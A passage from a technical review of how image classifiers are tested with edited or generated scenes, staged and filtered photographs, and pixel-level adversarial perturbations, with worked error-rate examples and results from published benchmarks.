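| People, on new scenes of the same kind | 96.0 | 82.0 |

A different method might be to paste in a shadow from another render, whereas the researchers made the wrong shadows in the training images by moving the light. Both methods produce the same fault, so the drop suggests that the model had partly learned traces of the method, such as a halo around the pasted area. Even in the easiest test, the model reported faults in about one in seven correct images.

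These renders are much simpler than edited photographs. On PICABench, a collection of images from real editing programs, the model answered 38.6 percent of questions about physical faults correctly, and 49.1 percent after training on another 20,000 examples. Larger or newer models may do better. But a detector trained on one program's mistakes could easily miss another's, so a scene may be physically impossible even if the detector finds no faults.

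### How often do image editors fail?

The label votes described above also show how often an editor produces the unusual scene requested. Wang, Wu and colleagues had Gemini make 936 such edits, and both annotators accepted 510 (54.5 percent). The acceptance rate was about 90 percent for a new colour or shape, but 51 percent for turning an object to face up or down, 38 percent for rearranging two objects, and 36 percent for changing an animal's number of legs. Some rejected pictures were ambiguous rather than wrong, for instance when the legs overlapped. Still, a test set of unusual arrangements will probably have many wrong labels if nobody checks the edits.

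Editors have more trouble when a request has consequences that it doesn't mention. *Is This Edit Correct?* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 editors on 1,000 such requests. For example, making a man look as if he has finished shaving means removing both the foam and the stubble. A vision-language model judged whether each result passed. The highest pass rates were 21 percent for physical consistency and 16 percent for consistency with surroundings, such as the season or the weather. The researchers chose difficult cases, so these rates don't apply to a simple change of colour. But adding fog or moving a lamp also changes the rest of the scene in ways that the instruction doesn't mention.

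Good editing models can also make changes that nobody requested. In the weather tests by Ruck and colleagues, altered scene content was the only reason given for 74 percent of the rejections of OpenAI's edits and 67 percent of the rejections of Qwen's. Such changes are worse for a classifier test than fake-looking fog, because they may alter the object that the label describes.

The automatic check on the seagulls and pigeons can catch some of these changes. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) requires an edit to change more than 10 percent of pixels inside the target area and less than 30 percent outside it. When an edit fails, one more attempt succeeds about a fifth of the time. On 128 edits, the check agreed with two human annotators 90 and 95 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. The check is therefore about as reliable as a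 person, but it can accept an edit that changed more than a quarter of the background, which is a lot if the classifier relies on the background.

### From realistic images to likely scenes

A realistic-looking image can still show a scene that the classifier will never receive. Wang, Song and colleagues argue that MIRAGE's scenes are plausible because they lie close to real ones and come from a model trained on real driving data. Images drawn at random from such a model would probably show common scenes more often than rare ones. A search instead selects images that cause errors, so the number of images it finds does not measure how often such scenes occur.

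As with the fallen and wet stop signs, each kind of scene adds its share p of the pictures in use times the classifier's error rate e on it. The overall error rate is therefore

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ.

Here is an invented example for a classifier of road signs.

| Kind of scene | Share of pictures | Error rate | Points added to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view in daylight | 85% | 1% | 0.85 |
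| Rain | 10% | 4% | 0.40 |
| Glare from a low sun | 4.9% | 10% | 0.49 |
| Snow covering part of the sign | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06 |

The overall error rate in use is 1.8 percent. A generated test set with 400 pictures of each kind would contain 4, 16, 40 and 240 errors, for an error rate of 18.75 percent, more than ten times the rate in use. Snow causes 80 percent of the errors in this test set, but eliminating all snow errors would lower the error rate in use by only 0.06 percentage points. Halving the errors caused by glare would lower it by about 0.25 percentage points.

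We can still get the right error rate from the same test set if we weight each picture by the share of its kind in use, divided by the share of that kind in the test set. A clear picture gets a weight of 85/25 = 3.4 and a snowy one 0.1/25 = 0.004. The weighted errors add up to 28.8 out of 1,600, which is 1.8 percent again. But the estimate is imprecise because nearly half of it comes from four errors in clear pictures. Adding a thousand clear pictures would improve it far more than adding a thousand snowy ones.

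The shares have to be estimated from a random sample of pictures from actual use, and the sample must be large if the scenes are rare. Measuring a share of 0.1 percent to within about a fifth takes roughly 25 sightings, which means labelling about 25,000 pictures. If 3,000 pictures contain no snow-covered sign, the true share could still be 0.1 percent. Neighbouring video frames provide less information than the same number of separate pictures.

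The error rate for each kind must also be measured on typical examples. If an editor adds only heavy snow, or a search keeps only the pictures that fail, the 60 percent will be too high, and no weighting between kinds can correct it. These shares also don't apply when an attacker chooses the scene.

Averages can also hide local problems. If all the snow-covered signs were in one mountain town that supplies 2 percent of the pictures, they would make up 5 percent of that town's pictures and add 3 percentage points to its error rate.

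## Do failures found in synthetic scenes also occur in real photographs?

A classifier that fails on a generated picture may still correctly classify a photograph of the same scene, even if the picture looks real, keeps its label and shows a common scene. The only way to find out whether the failure also occurs in real photographs is to test the classifier on them. Researchers have collected difficult photographs by filtering existing ones and by paying people to stage new ones.

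### Photographs that classifiers get wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, the collection of misclassified photographs that Collins and colleagues later compared with their generated images. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that mistaking one terrier for another would not count, and downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. Two copies of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the correct label more than 15 percent confidence. They also kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx. From the rest, they picked clear pictures that showed only one class.

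The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, cut these to 1,452 by limiting repeated confusions, and picked 80 of those by hand.

ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17 percent of them correctly, although classifiers usually get at least 90 percent right on ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same classes. The researchers estimate that their graduate students got about 90 percent of ImageNet-A right. Some of the classifier's errors suggest shortcuts, such as treating wood as a cue for nails or snow as a cue for shovels. Others look erratic. In a video of a swimming alligator, the predicted label jumped between unrelated classes from one frame to the next.

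The researchers discarded nearly every photograph that ResNet-50 could recognize, so its 2 percent score does not estimate how often it fails in use. This selection also makes ResNet-50 look worse than other networks. Suppose classifiers A and B each get 20 of 100 photographs wrong, and they share ten of these errors. On a test set made from A's errors, A scores 0 percent and B scores 50 percent, although they are equally good. A test set made from B's errors would reverse the result.

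Networks that weren't used for the filtering are easier to compare, but one similar to ResNet-50 will probably share more of its errors. ResNet-152, a larger version, classified 6.1 percent of ImageNet-A correctly, while DeiT-base, a transformer, classified 28.2 percent correctly. Some of that gap may come from the filtering, but similarity to ResNet-50 can't explain all of it, since a modified ResNet-152 reached 22.4 percent.

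The same bias can affect comparisons with people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) selected half of its images because they fooled a network called EfficientNet. It therefore also compared people and networks separately on the other half, which had not fooled EfficientNet.

### Photographs that people staged

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) avoided this bias by not using classifiers to select its photographs. The researchers paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object from a short list, and instructions on their phone gave a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles, all chosen at random. A box drawn over the camera's view showed how to line up the object.

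The researchers received 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. In 23 percent of the submissions, workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The researchers removed these partly because they were very easy for classifiers to recognize.

Of the 313 kinds of object, 113 match ImageNet classes. On these, the performance of six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40 to 45 percent from its ImageNet level. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the test for making the networks label whole scenes, often containing several objects, instead of only the part that showed the object. Labelling whole scenes could explain some of the drop, although Barbu and colleagues write that the objects were mostly centred and seldom hidden, and that many backgrounds were fairly uncluttered.

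ObjectNet also differs from the images that classifiers ordinarily handle. It shows objects in poses that are rare in daily life, such as an upside-down chair in a kitchen, and it has no cars, animals or anything else that a worker couldn't safely pick up and turn. Its error rates therefore apply to household objects in random poses.

Newer models do much better on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. In *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), ResNet-101 classified 32 percent of ObjectNet's pictures correctly, and a large CLIP model classified 67 percent correctly. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports an average accuracy of 77.7 percent for ViT-H/14, a large transformer, over five harder variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ImageNet-A is still in use. In *IronViT* (2026), PE-Core and SigLIP2, two models trained to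 match pictures with text, had the highest average accuracy over ImageNet and four variants, including ImageNet-A.

### What counts as the same failure?

Both collections show that real photographs can cause errors. They don't show that a particular synthetic error is real. Evidence for that comes in three strengths:

- **The same scene fails.** Someone rebuilds the synthetic scene with real objects, and the classifier gets the photograph wrong too.
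- **The same kind of scene fails.** Photographs that fit a description of the failing images cause more errors than other photographs of the same object.
- **Models rank in the same order.** Classifiers that do better on the synthetic images also do better on real ones.

The most direct check is to rebuild a synthetic scene with real objects and photograph it. In the 3DB experiment, the classifier's success or failure on a render matched its result on the photograph 85 percent of the time. Photographing a printout, as in the test of word-based attacks, copies the picture without rebuilding the scene. Finding existing photographs of similar scenes takes less work than building each one, and is more useful to a developer, who wants to fix errors on more than one picture. Someone who only has to choose between classifiers just needs them to rank in the same order on synthetic scenes and real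 photographs. The rankings can agree even if no single error recurs, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything.

### Searching for matching photographs

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, started with synthetic failures and then looked for real ones. They generated pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", until ResNet-50 had made enough errors of one kind. A captioning model described the misclassified pictures, and the researchers generated new pictures from the description to test whether the added details raised the error rate. ResNet-50 labeled 0.0014 percent of the flies from the plain prompt as bees. When the prompt added that the fly was on a flower, the rate was 0.72 percent, about 500 times as high. It labeled 1.73 percent of pictures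 of crayfish in a net as "chainlink fence", compared with 0.00047 percent for plain crayfish.

The researchers then used Google Image Search to find 30 photographs each for "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". Two of the flies on flowers were labelled as bees and four of the crayfish in nets were labelled as fences, while neither error occurred in the photographs from the plain "fly" and "crayfish" searches. These numbers are small. If flowers and nets made no difference, two errors among 60 flies would both fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time, and four errors among 60 crayfish would all fall in the net group about 6 percent of the time.

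A larger check covered 36 other failures. For each, the researchers downloaded the first 100 search results for the plain prompt and for the longer description, and ran five copies of ResNet-50 on them. The expected wrong label appeared for only six of the 36, and in those cases the longer description raised the error rate. The table shows four of these six.

| Scene | Wrong label | Generated, full description | Photographs, plain prompt | Photographs, full description |
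|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin in flight | Hummingbird | 7.4% | 1.1% | 10.3% |
| Orange and white chameleon holding a stick | Agama (another lizard) | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Lighthouse on a small island | Submarine | 12.5% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Lighter with a flame | Candle | 41.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

Wiles and colleagues suggest that the other 30 failures didn't appear because 100 photographs were too few. This is plausible for an error that occurs in one generated picture in a thousand. But six of the 30 had error rates of 12.5 percent or more on generated pictures. At 12.5 percent, the chance of seeing no error in 100 independent photographs is

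0.875¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000016,

or about two in a million. For white, fluffy feather boas, which ResNet-50 labelled as Maltese dogs in 42 percent of generated pictures, it is far smaller still. Either these errors are much rarer on real photographs, or the search didn't return the scenes described. The second explanation is quite possible for an envelope with a red dot on it, since the researchers downloaded the results automatically.

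Error rates on generated pictures poorly predict error rates on photographs. ResNet-50 misclassified 0.5 percent of the plain generated flies but 8 percent of the flies in ImageNet's test set, probably because the generator tends to produce typical views. The generator can also overrepresent rare traits; for example, about 9 percent of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 real crayfish.

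### Starting from a description

AdaVision, a tool by Gao and colleagues, looks for failures in real photographs instead of generated images. It starts with a phrase such as "stop sign" and retrieves matching photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. The user marks a few of the classifier's answers as right or wrong, and the next search looks for photographs that resemble the failures as well as the phrase. A language model suggests further phrases. Because AdaVision uses no synthetic images, it can't show that errors found in synthetic scenes recur in real photographs, but it does test whether a description of a scene can predict errors on new photographs.

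Users found, for example, that ViT-H/14 labelled pictures of kitchen counters "microwave" when there was no microwave, and pictures of witch hats "cauldron". The researchers took 30 such descriptions, five for each of six classes, and tested each on 50 new photographs. They counted an answer as wrong only if it named something that wasn't in the picture.

| Photographs | ViT-H/14 errors | ResNet-50 errors |
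|---|---|---|
| Plain search for the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Descriptions found with AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These descriptions had produced the most failures, but the photographs were new, so luck in the original search can't explain the difference. Users had found the descriptions by testing ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50 also failed on pictures matching them more than three times as often as on plain pictures. ViT-H/14 got 23 percent wrong in another set of photographs from Google Images, so the failures aren't limited to LAION-5B.

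A description that fits some of a classifier's failures doesn't always predict others. Gao and colleagues also tried a program that groups a classifier's ImageNet errors and captions each group automatically. On new photographs that fitted the captions, ViT-H/14 failed only 7 to 9 percent of the time. One caption clearly described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but the classifier got 90 percent of further examples right. The caption left out whatever had caused the original errors. Captions of synthetic failures can have the same problem, which may be another reason so few of the 36 recurred.

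### Shared errors and rankings

Zhang and colleagues made their test set, ImageNet-D, with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials to produce scenes such as a backpack in a wheat field. A large CLIP model got 94 to 96 percent of these pictures right, compared with 75 percent of ImageNet's photographs. The researchers then kept only the pictures that ResNet-50 and three versions of CLIP all got wrong, and had people check that the object was recognizable, which left 4,835 pictures.

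Requiring four classifiers to fail makes the set depend less on the quirks of any one, but the set still can't be used to score those four fairly. Among models not used in the selection, ResNet-101 got 12.6 percent right and another version of CLIP got 21.9 percent. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 got 72 percent, but its task was easier because it only had to choose between the correct label and one wrong label.

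Nobody in this study looked for real photographs of the same scenes, so the share of errors that would recur is unknown. Instead, the researchers collected the ImageNet photographs that the same four classifiers all got wrong. The other version of CLIP got 11.1 percent of these right, and the vision-language model MiniGPT-4 got 65.2 percent, compared with 72.0 percent on the generated pictures. Errors that several models share on generated pictures therefore spread to new models almost as reliably as shared errors on photographs. (When four classifiers all reject an ImageNet label, the label itself may be wrong, which would lower the scores on the photographs.)

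Published accuracies are also available for ten classifiers, seven conventional networks and three versions of CLIP, tested on both ImageNet-D and ObjectNet under the same conditions. In 36 of the 45 possible pairs, the same classifier scored higher on both tests. But those 36 include all 21 pairs of a CLIP model and a conventional network, and the CLIP model scored higher in each. Among the seven conventional networks, the order matched in only 14 of 21 pairs, compared with the ten or eleven expected by chance. ImageNet-D can therefore distinguish models of very different strength, but it is little help in choosing between similar ones.

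In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models and related image encoders on four difficult test sets. One was ImageNet-A, and another was RTA-100, which consists of 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, for example on a sticker. The third consists of ImageNet pictures with misleading words added digitally. For the fourth, they repeated Zhu and colleagues' word search with a newer generator and used 1,000 of the resulting animal pictures.

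CLIP correctly classified 38.25 percent of the generated animals. The researchers also tested "robust CLIP", versions of CLIP that other developers had trained further to withstand pixel-level perturbations. These correctly classified 34.17 percent of ImageNet-A and 31.6 percent of the photographs with misleading words, less than ordinary CLIP in both cases. SigLIP2 did best on nearly all the sets, and it also held up best at outlining objects and answering questions about the pictures. The generated animals caused the largest drops in both of those tasks and in classification.

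SigLIP2 leads on both photographs and generated pictures, which is some evidence that the rankings agree, but a generally better model would lead on both even if the errors had different causes. The paper calls all four sets "natural", although the animal pictures came from a search for images that fool a classifier. Jia and colleagues didn't compare these pictures with photographs of the same scenes, though Zhu and colleagues had made such a comparison on a small scale.

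### Predicting performance on another scanner

Stammel and colleagues compared synthetic and real results more closely, using the edited X-rays and mammograms described earlier. They wanted to predict how a classifier would perform on a new scanner or patient group without collecting diagnoses for a new test set.

In the generator's causal model, the scanner and the patient's recorded sex each affect the image but not each other. (For mammograms, the model includes only the scanner.) To alter a chest X-ray, the generator

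1. works out a set of hidden values which, together with the recorded scanner and sex, can reproduce the image;
2. replaces the recorded attribute, for instance the scanner type "Philips" with "IDC";
3. rebuilds the image from the new attribute and the old hidden values.

Keeping the hidden values is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

The researchers trained classifiers of three designs, with three random starts each, to detect pneumonia, using images from only one type of scanner or only one sex for each classifier. They then measured how its performance changed on altered images and on real images from the other group, which they had matched for age and pneumonia. They did the same for mammograms, with classifiers that sorted breasts into four density categories and were tested on three new scanners. For comparison, they also tried simple changes to the brightness, contrast, gamma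 (which mainly affects the midtones), sharpness and blur of the original images.

The table shows how closely the predicted changes in performance followed the real ones. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of results ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Change | Correlation, generator | Correlation, best simple change | τ, generator | τ, best simple change | Right direction, generator |
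|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

The generator also predicted the size of most score changes more accurately. For pneumonia, the researchers used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a classifier ranks patients with pneumonia above those without it. When classifiers trained on IDC images were tested on Philips images, their scores fell. The generator's predictions were off by 0.017 on average, while the simple image changes underestimated the drop and were off by 0.041 to 0.045. In the other direction, the real scores rose. Only the generator predicted the rise, but its average error of 0.032 was no better than the 0.031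 for blur.

A change in brightness also doesn't depend on which scanner a hospital is about to buy, so it predicts the same drop for all three new mammography scanners, while the real drops differed considerably. The generator's predictions differed by scanner, although they underestimated the largest drop.

The correlation of 0.93 makes the scanner test on chest X-rays look more informative than it is. It pools nine classifiers that moved to Philips images, where scores fell, with nine that moved to IDC images, where they rose. These 18 results form 153 pairs, and 81 pairs combine one result from each group. If the generator got only the direction right and ordered the classifiers within each group at random, τ would be about

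81/153 ≈ 0.53.

The actual value was 0.49. The generated images showed which move would cause problems, but apparently very little about which of the nine classifiers would perform best after it. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which is higher than the two groups alone could produce, so the ranking from generated images must also have had some classifiers within a group in the right order.

The researchers used only one strength of each simple change, so these changes might have done better at other strengths. The generator had the advantage of training on images from the new scanners, which a hospital may not have, though its training data included no diagnoses and no images from the test patients. The method therefore suits a hospital that already has many images from a new scanner but few confirmed diagnoses. It can't predict what will happen on a scanner whose images nobody has collected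 yet.

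## Can scene-level edits replace pixel-level perturbations in testing and training?

Scene-level edits can expose errors that also occur on real photographs, which pixel-level perturbations rarely do. But developers would lose several practical advantages of pixel-level perturbations if they switched.

A pixel-level test has an exact definition. If L is the loss, the test measures the average over labelled images of

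max L(f(x + d), y), for all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Two laboratories that both use the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255 are searching the same set of images. They can only approximate the maximum over that set, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most published defences to be incorrect. But because the norm and ε define the set, researchers at least have a claim to disprove. If an image editor G makes the changes, x + d becomes G(x, a), and the set of images depends on the editor, so installing a newer version changes the test.

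| | Pixel-level perturbation | Scene from a 3D renderer | Photograph edited by a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of images searched | Everything within ε | Chosen ranges of scene parameters | Whatever the generator can produce |
| Correct label | Stays the same if ε is small | Known, if the object is still recognizable | Needs checking |
| Main cost | Repeated runs of the classifier | 3D models and rendering | Image generation and label checks |
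| Proof that no error exists | Possible for small ε | Difficult | Would cover the generator's pictures, not real scenes |
| Most relevant to | Attackers who control the file | Viewpoint, light and position | Backgrounds, weather and appearance |

Generation time matters most in training. Adversarial training needs new images throughout, because the network's weaknesses change as it learns. NatADiff takes 103 seconds per image, so making one for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take a single processor more than four years. Developers who train on generated scenes therefore usually make them in advance, so the network trains on images that target an earlier version's weaknesses.

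Proofs are the other big difference. For the linear classifier described earlier, the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, so any image with a higher score is provably safe. For neural networks, one method is randomized smoothing, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite as an example of a certified defence. It classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the copies get that answer, no perturbation with an L2 length below

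σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99 percent, the safe distance is 0.58. (Since p comes from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.) In the earlier example, moving a picture sideways by one pixel changed it by about 17, so this proof wouldn't cover even that.

### Does protection against pixel changes carry over?

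If training against pixel-level perturbations also protected classifiers against changes to the scene, developers could use that method, which takes fewer resources, for both. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Investigating Distributional Robustness* using BigGAN, a generator that makes ImageNet-style pictures in a series of layers. The early layers mostly determine the objects and their layout, and the later layers mostly determine textures and fine detail.

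The researchers added computed changes to the numbers inside these layers, scaling each change to how much that number normally varies. They gradually raised the limit on the size of the changes until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label. In one example, the classifier labeled a volcano "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted and a rocky outcrop appeared in the foreground. A person who didn't know the purpose of the experiment checked the labels, and the researchers left out pictures whose correct label had changed.

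The table gives the average size of the change needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. The numbers are only comparable within a column.

| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 perturbations | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ perturbations | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

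Dunn and colleagues conclude that adversarial training against pixel changes is "counterproductive", but this is true only of the first six layers, where the adversarially trained networks failed after changes about a third as large as those that fooled the ordinary ResNet-50. In the last six layers, they withstood changes 14 to 19 times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50 did, and when all layers could be changed, more than eight times as large. EfficientNet, a more accurate network, did equally well in the all-layer test without adversarial training.

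The researchers suggest that adversarially trained networks learn to ignore texture and so depend more on large features, some of which are also unreliable cues. Another possible explanation is that the search worked less well against the ordinary networks. The search follows the classifier's gradients, and if those gradients are misleading in the early layers, the figures of 89 and 97 overstate how robust the ordinary networks are. On handwritten digits, adversarial training made no difference to large-scale changes.

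Recent results also give little reason to expect adversarial training to protect against scene changes. The 2026 instruction search and NatADiff both fooled adversarially trained networks, though such networks tend to be less accurate to begin with. In the 2026 audit's fairer comparison, robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on difficult photographs.

### Attacks that the developer didn't expect

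Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested a wider range of changes in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, later revised to include newer models). Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has eight main attacks. Some overlay snowflakes, wood-grain rings, coloured polygons or patches of noise. Others warp or pixelate the picture, shift its colours in horizontal bands, or alter its JPEG-compressed form. Each attack uses the classifier's gradients to find the most harmful values for a limited set of adjustable numbers, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The set of images it can produce is therefore exactly defined, and those images can lie far outside the usual norm ball.

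Developers are not allowed to train on these eight attacks. The score, UA2, is the classifier's average accuracy under all of them. The attacks are set to a strength at which people in a study could still recognize the pictures.

| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | L∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 | Snow attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 15.6% |
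| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 4.0% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Training against pixel changes did carry over to these attacks, but at a high price. L2 training raised ResNet-50's score by 12.3 points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 20. By Goodfellow's rule for weighing the two kinds of error, this reduces the total number of errors only if

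q × 12.3 > (1 − q) × 20,

that is, if more than 62 percent of all pictures come from attackers who use these methods.

ConvNeXt-V2-large has no resistance to the L∞ attack, yet it scores higher than both adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. DINOv2, which learned mostly from unlabelled pictures, has the highest score without adversarial training. Both models are much larger than ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. ViT-base with adversarial training comes close to DINOv2. Combining methods helped on CIFAR-10, where L∞ training alone scored 37.3 percent, blending training pictures with other patterns scored 15.0 percent, and the two together scored 45.1 percent.

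None of the eight attacks in ImageNet-UA moves the camera or changes the background. Even the snow attack only overlays computed flakes on an existing image. The benchmark therefore tests whether protection extends beyond the norm ball, but provides little evidence about whether it extends to different scenes.

### Training on edited pictures

The alternative is to train on the scenes themselves. Li, Togo and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, used LANCE's method of editing photographs through their captions. They tested three networks on four ImageNet classes (dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt and ski), then trained each network's final layer further on edited pictures aimed at the weaknesses they had found. To keep the network from forgetting what it knew, they mixed the old and new values of that layer:

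0.7 × old + 0.3 × new.

They had made the edits from the same collection of photographs as one of their test sets, so they also gathered a new set of difficult real photographs. The table shows top-five accuracy averaged over the four classes. "Standard" means further training on pictures that were flipped, rotated, cropped, partly masked or changed in colour.

| Test photographs | Network | No further training | Standard | Edited pictures |
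|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source collection | ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Source collection | DenseNet-121 | 83.4% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Source collection | VGG-16 | 79.3% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| New photographs | ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
| New photographs | DenseNet-121 | 79.2% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| New photographs | VGG-16 | 61.5% | 61.3% | 64.2% |

Training with edited pictures raised accuracy on the new photographs by an average of 2.7 percentage points over standard training. The largest gain was ResNet-50's on howler monkeys, from 78 to 89 percent. Standard training did better in two of the twelve comparisons. Judging by the published percentages, each class appears to have had only 65 to 80 new photographs, so one photograph changes accuracy by more than a point, and some of the smaller gains represent just one more correctly classified photograph.

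The results also cover only pictures from the four classes. A network that had come to predict "howler monkey" too often would score higher on howler monkeys, but the table wouldn't show its new errors on other animals.

Results from other studies are hard to compare because the test sets differ so much. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet training set correctly classified 76.7 percent of ImageNet's ordinary test photographs. Its accuracy was 65.2 percent on ImageNet-V2 (a newer set collected in much the same way), 24.4 percent on sketches, 25.4 percent on ImageNet-R (drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions), and 2.5 percent on ImageNet-A.

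*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that further training on its generated pictures improved a ResNet-50 by more than 10 percent on ImageNet-R. That test set includes drawings, and a classifier can get better at recognizing drawings of dogs without getting better at recognizing dogs in fog. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) reports that adding faces with edits such as make-up to the training data raised a gender classifier's accuracy from 91 to 95 percent on its own test set. This doesn't show how the classifier would do on unusual photographs.

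Wrong labels do more damage in training than in testing, because the network learns from them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a way to catch them. The method edits a picture until the classifier gives it a chosen new label, and a "teacher" then judges whether the class has really changed. If the edit turns the grass around a cow to sand and the classifier labels the cow a camel, the teacher rejects the new label and the picture is added to the training data as a cow. If the edit gives the animal a hump, the classifier may be right, and the picture is left out. The result depends on how reliable the teacher is.

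Generated images can also help without any edits. Kaufmann and colleagues compared a network trained against L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 with one trained on a generated version of the dataset a thousand times as large. Training on the generated version raised the score against unforeseen attacks from 41.5 to 51.5 percent and ordinary accuracy from 86.1 to 92.4 percent. The network trained on generated images also faced perturbations half as large, which probably accounts for some of the gain in ordinary accuracy.

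### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In 2018 Brown and colleagues proposed a contest without a norm-ball constraint. Defenders would submit a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers could submit any picture, as long as the human judges all agreed that it showed a bird or a bicycle.

A single confident mistake would break a defence. A defence could always abstain on attackers' pictures, but one that always abstained would be useless, so each also had to answer correctly on 80 percent of a private set of clean pictures. The first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half was for attackers.

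This test is extremely hard. Defenders had to publish their code and trained models, so attackers could search for mistakes privately and submit only the images that worked. If a defence made a confident mistake on one clear photograph in a million, an attacker who ran it on a million photographs would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, without computing any perturbation. A winning defence would have had to be far more reliable than any ordinary test set could show. It might still have been of little use on unusual scenes, since it could abstain on all of them.

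The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge began with a warm-up against fixed attacks: shifts and rotations, plus two kinds of pixel-level perturbation. One is SPSA, an L∞ attack that estimates gradients by trial, and the other is the boundary attack, which looks for small L2 perturbations. Google Research announced in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that the full contest would start once participants had conclusively beaten these attacks. The scoreboard on the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, records their progress, with accuracy measured at 80 percent coverage.

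| Defence | Clean | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary ResNet, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li developed TRADESv2, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes how they adapted an adversarial training method to handle shifts and rotations too. The last entry apparently solved the warm-up, and the organizers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing the full contest. That notice was still on the page in November 2025. The code that Brown and colleagues published was last changed in September 2020, and there is no sign that the full contest ever began.

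The contest therefore never tested a defence against unrestricted attacks. The perfect scores came from fixed attacks that defenders knew in advance, and the organizers had warned that some defences would work only against those attacks.

### Why study perturbations nobody will meet?

One reason Carlini and colleagues give for testing with adversarial examples, apart from defending against attackers, is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure, while a search might find one quickly. A strong search that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence of safety than a million successful random tests. But that evidence covers only the images searched, so a norm-ball search can't rule out a failure in snow.

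The other reason is to compare machines with people. A classifier can match people's accuracy on ordinary photographs and still fail after changes that nobody would notice, so it must be recognizing objects in a different way.

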